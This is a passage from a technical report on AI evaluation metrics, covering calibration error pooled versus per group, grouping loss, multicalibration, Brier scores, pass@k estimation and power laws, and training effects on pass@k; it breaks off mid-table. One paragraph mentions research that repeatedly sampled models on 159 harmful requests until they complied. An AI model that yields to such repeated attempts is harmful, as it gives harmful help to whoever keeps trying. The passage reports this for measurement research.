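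A larger gap can come from worse members, so it does not guarantee a better ensemble. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement between models during training, the gap grew at every model size, but the members' own losses rose by nearly as much. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that encouraging disagreement had opposite effects on ensembles of large and small networks. Methods that build an ensemble with less compute reduce the gap. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that sharing the first half of training across runs removes about 63% of the gap.

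The gap is very small in some fields. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied models for networks such as molecules and road maps in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*. On classification tasks, ensembles of five raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1% over a single model, compared with about 20% in well-known image-recognition studies. The best single runs sometimes matched or beat the ensemble, which is possible because Jensen's inequality guarantees an improvement only over the average member.

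Vieira and colleagues suggest choosing the best seed on validation data and running only that model, which might keep most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues instead trained a single model on the original data mixed with text generated by their ensemble of eight. This model had a log-loss of 3.36 and kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the parameters.

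## Calibration error measured on everyone together or group by group

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. Evaluators can compute ECE on all answers together, or for each group of questions and then average. Pooling generally gives the lower figure, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in another. In a 2026 experiment with four small language models, one model had the second-best pooled ECE but the worst ECE when averaged over subject areas.

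### Computing ECE

A model's confidence may be a number that it writes beside its answer, the probability it gives to the option it chose, or a measure of how consistently it repeats the answer. To calculate ECE, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With N answers, of which nₘ fall in bin m:

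ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here is an example with 100 answers in three bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. The model is slightly underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. The formula takes the absolute value in each bin before averaging over bins, so opposite errors cancel only within a bin, which can contain answers from very different groups of questions.

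### How errors cancel between groups

Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the confidence. For group g and bin m, let D_gm be the sum of y − c over the group's answers in that bin. It is positive if the model is underconfident there and negative if it is overconfident. Then:

- pooled ECE (average first) = (1/N) Σₘ |Σ_g D_gm|
- size-weighted average of the groups' ECEs (transform first) = (1/N) Σₘ Σ_g |D_gm|

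By the triangle inequality, |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|, so the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average over groups. In each bin, the two sums differ by twice the smaller of the groups' total overconfidence and total underconfidence. If all groups in a bin err in the same direction, the difference is zero, even if some groups have much larger errors.

The inequality requires the same bins for every group. Some evaluators instead choose bins that hold equal numbers of answers, so the bin boundaries differ between groups and the pooled figure can exceed the group-by-group one.

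The inequality also requires weighting the groups by size. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested a model that judges from video whether a robot completed its task. The model's ECE was 0.032 on 268 recordings of a robot it had trained on, 0.148 on 459 recordings from unfamiliar settings, and 0.027 on 135 videos from the public. The average is 0.093 when weighted by size but 0.069 with equal weights, so a pooled ECE could exceed the equal-weight average.

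When calibration error is measured on everyone together, overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another, and this can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models answer the same questions from two groups of equal size, and both always state a confidence of 0.7.

| | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Pooled ECE | Average of the groups' ECEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
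| Model A | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 65% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model A has a lower pooled ECE than model B but a higher average ECE across groups. A company that wants to predict how many of its chatbot's answers will be wrong next month can rely on A's confidence, as long as the mix of questions stays the same. A user who asks only about group 2 is better off relying on B's, because A's answers to those questions are right only half the time at 70% confidence.

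### Four small models in four subject areas

Hedna, Strich and colleagues published both pooled and separate ECEs in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026). Their method, SECL, adjusts a model while it is in use. It asks the model whether its answer is true, compares this judgement with its judgements of alternative answers, and trains the model to state a confidence closer to the result. They tested it on 500 questions from each of four sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The averages in the table are calculated from their ECEs for each set.

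| Model | Pooled ECE before | Average of four ECEs before | Pooled ECE after | Average of four ECEs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.198 | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.273 | 0.056 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.252 | 0.110 | 0.174 |

Before the adjustment, pooled ECE and the average across groups were close for every model, which suggests that the models erred mostly in the same direction. Afterwards, Gemma ranked second by pooled ECE but last by the average. Its ECE was 0.356 in mathematics, where it got only 18% of the questions right, so it was almost certainly still overconfident there. Its pooled ECE was just 0.056, which is possible only if it was underconfident on many other questions.

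The benefit of SECL also looks smaller when the evaluator scores each subject separately. SECL reduced pooled ECE by 56% to 78%, but it reduced the average of the four subject ECEs by 30% to 60%. For Gemma, pooled ECE fell by 78% and the average fell by 30%. The ECE on science questions rose for all four models, including from 0.108 to 0.198 for Llama 3.1-8B.

When Hedna and colleagues presented the subjects in reverse order, Gemma's pooled ECE after the adjustment rose from 0.056 to 0.149, while the average of its four ECEs fell only from 0.191 to 0.182. The original order looks far better by pooled ECE and slightly worse by the average. Most of the difference in pooled ECE came from how well the errors happened to cancel.

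A low pooled ECE can mean little, as a trivial method shows. If Gemma gave every answer a confidence of 0.515, its overall accuracy, its pooled ECE would be 0. The average of its four ECEs would be 0.168, also lower than SECL's 0.191. But this method doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Unlike SECL, it also needs labelled answers to find the overall accuracy.

### Languages and scientific fields

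Pooling hides differences in the size of errors between groups even when the errors don't cancel out. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions that people had translated into 14 languages besides English. They calculated ECE for each language and then averaged the results.

| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages |
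|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 |

All eight families except Olmo3 were better calibrated in English than in other languages. Aya, a family designed for many languages, was overconfident both in English and in the other languages as a whole. Pooling its answers would therefore cancel few of the errors, but the pooled figure would not show that its ECE was 0.163 in Japanese and 0.321 in Korean. LLaMA3 had the largest gap between English and other languages, although its ECEs outside English are hard to reconcile with its other scores.

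*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compared three fields of biology: the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Models read up to 16 experimental results and stated the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The team calculated the calibration error for each field's 2,000 test cases, then averaged the three figures. The open model Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, had errors of 0.337, 0.277 and 0.316 before training that rewarded accurate probabilities, and 0.017, 0.052 and 0.026 afterward.

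When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed roughly calibrated, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. They caution that the calibration may have held because exactly half the hypotheses in every field were true. In a field where only a tenth were true, the same probabilities could be far too high.

### Grouping loss

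ECE by subject or language can detect only differences between the groups that an evaluator has chosen. Grouping loss measures the variation that remains among answers with the same stated confidence, whatever its source. Let s be the stated confidence, C(s) the overall accuracy at that confidence, and Q the true chance that a particular answer is correct. With squared errors:

grouping loss = average of (Q − C(s))²

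The grouping loss is the variance of Q around C(s), averaged over confidence levels. It is also the Jensen gap between the average of the groups' squared calibration errors and the squared error of the pooled answers. For model A, Q is 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in the other, while C is 0.7. The groups' squared errors average 0.04 and the pooled squared error is 0, so the grouping loss is 0.04.

Nobody can observe Q for a single answer, so Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) estimated a lower bound on the grouping loss in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They used a decision tree to divide questions by the model's internal representation of them, looking for groups whose accuracy differed at the same confidence. The true loss would be higher if Q also varied within those groups.

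They asked for people's years of birth, the founders of companies and the composers of pieces of music, and measured confidence by how consistently a model answered the same question. For Mistral-7B's answers about the births of 5,000 people, confidence was close to accuracy overall. But calibration was better for people with many Wikipedia links to them than for people with few. It was also satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the size of these differences is mainly of historical interest.

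The more lasting result concerns recalibration, which uses questions with known answers to adjust a model's confidence after it has answered. The table shows LLaMA-7B's results on composers, in the study's units.

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 25.56 | 4.67 |
| One adjustment for all questions | 0.16 | 8.83 |
| Separate adjustment for each of eight groups | 0.45 | 0.93 |

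The single adjustment removed over 99% of the calibration loss but nearly doubled the grouping loss. A likely reason is that it gave the same new confidence to answers that previously had different ones, so answers that were less alike ended up together. Separate adjustments reduced both losses on questions about particular people and things, but Chen and colleagues found no advantage on open-ended questions.

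### QA-calibration and multicalibration

Some researchers require calibration within groups instead of measuring the variation afterwards. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) call a model QA-calibrated if, within each group, a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are correct. To measure the error, they first calculate each group's calibration error and then average the results, weighted by group size.

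The paper illustrates the idea with two users. A model answers two questions for each user, always with a stated confidence of 0.8. It gets both of the first user's questions wrong and both of the second user's right, so its calibration error is 0.8 for the first user and 0.2 for the second. The paper gives the mean of these, 0.5, as the model's average error. Pooling the four answers instead gives an accuracy of 0.5 and therefore an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.3.

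Manggala and colleagues form groups without labelling topics by hand. They convert each question and answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then repeatedly divide the resulting space. They tested the approach on MMLU with the models Mistral and Gemma. When Mistral stated its confidence as a number, its group-level error was 0.639. Three methods designed for pooled calibration reduced this to between 0.258 and 0.362, and the best method that used the groups reduced it to 0.149. The main results include only the group-level error, so they do not show how much of it a pooled ECE would have missed.

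Multicalibration extends the requirement to overlapping groups. The same question can be about mathematics, require only school knowledge and be in Spanish, and the confidence has to be right for each of these groups. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, form such groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A set of confidence scores is approximately multicalibrated if, for every group g:

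average squared calibration error in g < α / (share of all answers in g)

Here α is a tolerance the developer chooses. The allowed error is larger for smaller groups. With α = 0.001, the typical error can be about 0.045 for a group with half of all the answers and about 0.32 for a group with 1% of them. A developer who wants to protect a small minority therefore needs a very small α and enough data to check it.

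The basic algorithm rounds the confidence scores to a grid and looks for the combination of group and confidence level that contributes the most squared error. It shifts those scores by their average error, then repeats the search until every group meets the tolerance. For model A, it would raise the confidence in group 1 to 0.9 and lower it in group 2 to 0.5. On real data, the algorithm can fit noise because some combinations contain very few answers. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by adjusting all answers at or below a given confidence together, so that each step uses more data.

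### How much of the gap is noise

The main objection to group-level ECE is that it is biased upwards in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model will rarely have an accuracy of exactly 70% on a finite set of answers, and the absolute value counts any departure as error. If the model gives n answers with confidence p, its expected ECE is approximately:

√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

For p = 0.7, this is 0.012 with 1,000 answers and 0.052 with 50. Dividing 1,000 answers at random into 20 groups of 50 would raise the average ECE from 0.012 to 0.052, even though the groups differ only by chance. With one answer per group, the average would be 0.42. The bias is greatest when the true error is near zero. If a model is overconfident by 0.20, noise makes the measured gap larger in some groups and smaller in others, so the average hardly changes.

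In the SECL experiment, each of the four subjects had 500 answers, so the pooled ECE used 2,000. If the models had been perfectly calibrated, with answers spread evenly over five to ten bins, noise alone would have made the average of the four subject ECEs about 0.02 higher than the pooled ECE. After the adjustment, the differences were 0.023 and 0.029 for the two Llama models, and noise could explain most or all of that, but it cannot explain the differences of 0.064 for Phi and 0.135 for Gemma. Gemma's fall below Llama 3.1-8B is therefore probably real, but it is uncertain whether Gemma really ranks behind Phi, from which it differs by 0.017.

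An evaluator who has the individual answers can test for real differences between groups by randomly shuffling the group labels within each confidence bin and recalculating the average ECE across groups, many times over. Shuffling keeps the pooled ECE and the number of answers from each group in each bin the same, but removes any real difference between groups. If the original average is well above the shuffled ones, the groups differ by more than chance would produce.

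To estimate how much ECE noise alone would create, the evaluator can also simulate a calibrated model, marking each answer as correct with a probability equal to its stated confidence. With squared errors, there is a direct correction for a bin with n answers that all have the same confidence:

corrected squared gap = (accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

Suppose 50 answers have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.64. Subtracting the correction of 0.0047 from the squared gap of 0.0036 gives a slightly negative result, so there is no evidence of miscalibration. The evaluator should keep such negative values when averaging over groups, because replacing them with zero would bring the upward bias back.

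Igoe and colleagues replace the bins with a smooth curve, so the calibration error no longer depends on where the bins begin and end. They point out that the upward bias remains. Resampling the test cases to estimate uncertainty adds more noise, so the range can lie mostly above the measured value. For their trained model's predictions about drugs, the calibration error was 0.017 and the range was 0.014 to 0.039.

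Reliable estimates for every group take a lot of data. To guarantee that confidence is within 0.1 of the true accuracy in every bin of every group, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 answers per bin when there are 1,000 in total, and about 500 when there are 20,000. If groups are too small for this, a statistical model can combine an overall adjustment with a smaller correction for each group. Their best results on MMLU generally came from methods that shared data between groups.

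### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids the difference between pooled and group-level results. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that always reports 0.5 confidence scores 0.25. The formula squares each answer's error before averaging, so the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size, equals the pooled score, as with log-loss. After the SECL adjustment, Gemma's Brier scores in the four subjects were 0.271, 0.238, 0.213 and 0.293. Their average is 0.254, the same as its pooled Brier score, whereas the average of its ECEs was more than three times its pooled ECE.

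However, the Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the sum of the calibration loss, the grouping loss and an irreducible loss, which comes from the uncertainty that would remain even if the confidence always equalled Q.

| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.23 |

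Model A has the better Brier score because it is right 70% of the time and model B only 65%. But the Brier score cannot distinguish model A from a model with a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 70% in both groups. That model would also score 0.21, with an irreducible loss of 0.21 and no grouping loss.

The decomposition also helps check published figures. For LLaMA3 in Chinese, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.42, an accuracy of 23% and almost no ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The calibration loss must be at least the square of the ECE, or 0.18, and the other two losses should add about 0.18. The Brier score should then be at least about 0.35, but they report 0.20. One of the figures may be wrong, or the two scores may use different confidence values.

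A model can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated. Igoe and colleagues trained one version of their model to output a probability directly and another to write it as text. The first had the better Brier score, 0.177 against 0.193, but about twice the calibration error, 0.066 against 0.032. Its Brier score was better because it was better at separating true hypotheses from false ones. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 could also separate them to some extent, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score from always predicting 0.5.

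## Pass@k: success in at least one of several attempts

Pass@k is the probability that an AI system solves a task at least once in k attempts, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. Developers use it mainly for programming and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. They apply its nonlinear formula to each task and then average the results. Applying the formula to the average success rate instead gives a higher figure whenever tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 0.60, but applying the formula to its average success rate gives 0.9999.

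### Estimating pass@k for one task

Let p be the per-task success probability, the chance that a model solves one particular task in a single attempt. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators have to work from a sample of attempts. They could make k attempts and record whether any succeeded, but that result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used more attempts than k. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. For each problem they made n = 200 attempts, counted the number c that passed every test, and calculated

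estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs contain the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for any n ≥ k. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically. It also follows because any k attempts picked at random from n independent attempts are themselves independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k.

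Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the formula is concave and the observed rate is noisy. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.44 instead of 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that some of the bias remained even when n was more than five times k. With this estimate, a model could seem to improve merely because its developer made more attempts.

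### From one task to a benchmark

For N tasks with success probabilities pᵢ and average p̄, the two orders are:

- transform first (pass@k): T = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]
- average first: S = 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

For k of 2 or more, S is never below T. The table compares two models at k = 10.

| | Success probability | Average | Transform first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 on every task | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
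| Model B | 1 on 60% of tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.9999 |

Model A is far ahead if the evaluator transforms first, but model B is slightly ahead if the evaluator averages first. Repeated attempts do not help B, because it solves every task it can on the first attempt. The average-first figure is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts when each attempt is at a new, randomly chosen task. Someone who wants a solution to one particular task needs the transform-first figure, which is why evaluators calculate pass@k per task.

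Chen and colleagues give the success probabilities of Codex on three HumanEval problems, which are enough to show how the gap develops.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium problem | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hard problem | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three (transform first) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Formula applied to the average (average first) | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

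On all of HumanEval, the older model GPT-J had a pass@1 of 11.6% and a pass@100 of 27.7%. With 11.6% as its input, the formula predicts a pass@100 above 99.99%. The two measured figures may come from different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.8 at k = 100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. The effect of temperature is far too small to explain the 72-point gap between the predicted and measured pass@100.

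At k = 2, the gap S − T is exactly the variance of the success probabilities across tasks. Readers can therefore calculate this variance from two published scores:

σ² = 1 − (1 − pass@1)² − pass@2

For model B, this is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24, and for model A it is 0. For large k, however, the variance alone is not enough to estimate the gap. At k = 10, the variance approximation from the start of the report gives a gap of 0.007 for model B, while the true gap is 0.40.

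A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct attempt. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the HumanEval problems at least once in 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, the model solved 44.5%.

### The power law

On a single task with success probability p, the probability of failure falls exponentially, since each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. The average over a benchmark can fall much more slowly. If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. On a task with p = 0.5, the failure rate is 0.1% after 10 attempts and less than one in 10³⁰ after 100.

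The slow decline comes from tasks with probabilities near zero. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most tasks with p well above 1/k, so the remaining failures are mainly on tasks with p below about 1/k. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Suppose that near zero the density of tasks with success probability p is roughly c·p^(b−1), where c and b are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and substituting z = kp gives

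1 − pass@k ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) c p^(b−1) dp = c Γ(b) k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is a constant. The failure rate is a power law in k with exponent b. A smaller b means that more tasks are close to impossible and that the failure rate falls more slowly as k grows.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that the relation holds in both directions. If the density behaves like C·p^(b−1) near zero, then for large k

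−log(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

and, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can arise only from such a density. They use minus the logarithm of pass@k, which is almost equal to the failure rate when that rate is small.

They checked the theory on results that other researchers had collected from Pythia language models on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and from repeated attempts to get models to answer 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem and request fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rates followed power laws for every model except Llama 3 8B. That model answered every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no cluster of success probabilities near zero. Its average failure rate fell faster than a power law, as the theorem implies.

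Schaeffer and colleagues also used the distribution of success rates to predict the exponent, by fitting a curve to the distribution and calculating the exponent from that curve. On simulated data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the averages.

Levi (2024, *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*) had earlier derived a power law by assuming that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The fitted exponents for several models on code and mathematics were typically about 0.35, at which halving the failure rate takes about seven times as many attempts. Levi also fitted the same data well with a second model, in which all tasks are equally hard but successive attempts become less independent. A good fit to the average curve therefore doesn't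 show that heterogeneity is the cause. Results for individual tasks are better evidence. Also, attempts that a model generates separately from the same prompt are independent by design, contrary to the second model's assumption.

Heterogeneity also affects how many tasks a developer can solve with a fixed total number of attempts. Meir and colleagues compare two strategies:

- **Finish each task before starting the next.** A task takes 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost per solution is the average of 1/p (transform first).
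- **Make one attempt at each task in turn and drop the solved ones.** While the supply of untried tasks lasts, each attempt succeeds with probability p̄, so the average cost per solution is 1/p̄ (average first).

If half of the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, the first strategy needs an average of 51 attempts per solution and the second needs about 4. The second strategy's advantage shrinks once only hard tasks remain. When b is below 1, the average of 1/p is infinite, and the number of tasks the first strategy solves grows only as the budget raised to the power b. With b = 0.35, ten times the budget would solve about 2.2 times as many tasks.

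### Crossing curves and reinforcement learning

The ranking of two models can change as k grows. Model B above leads model A by 0.60 to 0.50 at k = 1, but A leads by 0.75 to 0.60 at k = 2. Pass@1 depends only on the average success probability. At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success probabilities near zero, so a model with a higher average can score lower if it has more such tasks.

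Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models before and after reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts problems that a program can check, and successful answers become more likely. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

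Success rates on individual problems explain the pattern. After training, more Minerva problems had success rates near 1 and fewer had rates of 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of 0. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions had a higher pass@k than the original model at every k.

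Critics have objected to both the metric and the amount of training. Some researchers count an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct, and others report that longer training on more varied problems does extend what a model can solve. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue that large k rewards guessing. One of their tests used probability questions whose correct answers took only 30 different values, so a program that guessed among them at random would have a pass@100 of about 0.97.

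Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the crossings. Yue and colleagues found similar ones in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K mathematics problems the models solved. The original model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Reduced variety in the trained models' output does not fully explain the crossings either. Raising their temperature until their output was as varied as the original model's helped slightly, but they still fell behind.

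### Testing whether a crossing is real

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that both sides of this dispute assumed the crossings were real, though a crossing on a graph can be noise. Pass@20 and pass@21 are estimated from the same attempts, so a difference between models that stays below zero over many values of k may provide little independent evidence. Separate error bars at each k cannot show whether a crossing is real.

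Yang's test uses the difference D(k) between the two models' pass@k on the same problems. It recalculates this difference thousands of times, each time giving every problem a random weight that stays the same at every k. The results give a band that should contain the whole true D(k) curve with 95% confidence. A crossing counts as supported only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k.

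Yang first tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The curves for all four crossed between k = 25 and k = 74, but only one crossing narrowly passed the statistical test, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other crossings may still be real. For ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the test had only about a 14% chance of confirming a crossing of the expected size.

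The token limit strongly affected the results, because an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. DeepScaleR, another model with 1.5 billion parameters, showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an unsupported one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the original model ran out in 30.6% of attempts and DeepScaleR in 12.2%. That limit therefore hid the crossing by lowering the original model's score more than DeepScaleR's.

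Yang then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, first behind between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, first behind between k = 12 and 63 |
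| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The early gains are several times larger than the late losses. The losses matter mainly to someone who can run dozens of attempts and check them all.

### What happens to individual problems

Training had very different effects on problems that the original model solved equally often. The original model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Each half of the attempts gave almost the same result, so the difference was not due to chance.

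This kind of spread lowers pass@k even if the average success probability stays the same. To test how much it contributed to the crossing, Yang fitted a statistical model to the results and replaced each problem's success probability after training with the average for problems of the same original difficulty. This amounts to averaging before applying the formula. The crossing disappeared for ProRL and moved from k = 23 to k = 51 for DeepScaleR. Heterogeneity therefore explains all of the crossing for ProRL and part of it for DeepScaleR.

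Out of 1,060 problems, ProRL and DeepScaleR each lost 33, meaning that the original model solved them at least once and the trained model never did. The published differences imply that ProRL solved 11 problems that the original model never solved, and that DeepScaleR solved 12. Without the lost problems, both trained models are ahead at k = 128, but this is true by construction because removing every lost problem can leave only ties and gains. A more informative result is that the curves still crossed when Yang instead removed the 33 hardest problems that the original model had solved.

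On the lost problems, the trained model finished normally and gave an answer in more than 99% of attempts, and a single wrong answer accounted for just over half of all attempts. Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to each of nine lost problems from an earlier run. Even with the first 4,096 tokens, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

In further experiments, Yang trained versions of one small model and measured them up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the original at around k = 200 and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems by k = 4,096, although only one of these crossings met the full test. A version trained on written solutions stayed ahead of the original at every k and solved 24 more problems by the end.

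These results support a narrower conclusion than Yue and colleagues drew. Reinforcement learning can make a few solvable problems practically unsolvable, but on average it also raised success rates on hard problems. Neither study tested models with more than 32 billion parameters.

Yang makes five recommendations:

- Report the token limit and how often each model reached it, and check whether a higher limit changes the result.
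- Add problems before adding attempts. With about a million attempts in total, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each gave an 88% chance of detecting a loss, while 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each gave 49%.
- Use a band for the whole curve to confirm a crossing.
- Check whether problems of equal difficulty respond alike before describing the effect of training with a single curve.
- Measure pass@k directly at any k that a claim concerns.

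The last recommendation limits how far anyone can extrapolate a power law. Problems with success probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 will usually both show no successes in 256 attempts. But within 4,096 attempts, a model would solve the first with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.04. When Yang predicted the results at k = 4,096 from 256 attempts, the best estimate had the wrong sign for two of the five trained versions.

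Developers also design training methods to improve the whole pass@k curve. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that giving too much weight to successful attempts narrows the range of a model's output. As training proceeds, their method changes how much weight it gives to successes versus failures and to easy versus hard problems. On a programming benchmark, it outperformed a standard method at every value of k they tested.

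### Cover@tau

Dragoi and colleagues propose a score that shows the distribution of success probabilities directly. Cover@τ (tau) is the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ:

Cover@τ = (1/N) × (number of tasks with pᵢ ≥ τ)

Model A from the earlier example has a Cover@0.2 of 100% and a Cover@0.8 of 0%, while model B has 60% on both. A plot of Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1 resembles the plots that Agarwal and colleagues recommended for showing the share of runs above each score.

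Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

The weight at threshold τ is the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k at p = τ, which is k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 1, every weight is 1, so the area under the curve is pass@1. As k grows, the weight shifts towards low thresholds. Thresholds below 0.1 have 65% of the weight for pass@10, and thresholds below 0.05 have over 99% for pass@100.

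If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. Yang proves a more general result, which implies that two pass@k curves cannot cross more often than the Cover@τ curves do. However, a pass@k at least as high for every k does not imply a Cover@τ at least as high at every threshold. For example, a model that solves each task with probability 0.5 has a pass@k at least as high, for every k, as a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, but their Cover@τ curves cross at τ = 0.5.

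Dragoi and colleagues compared training methods for a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for three of them on a test of symbolic integration.

| Training method | Pass@1 (%) | Cover@0.2 (%) | Cover@0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
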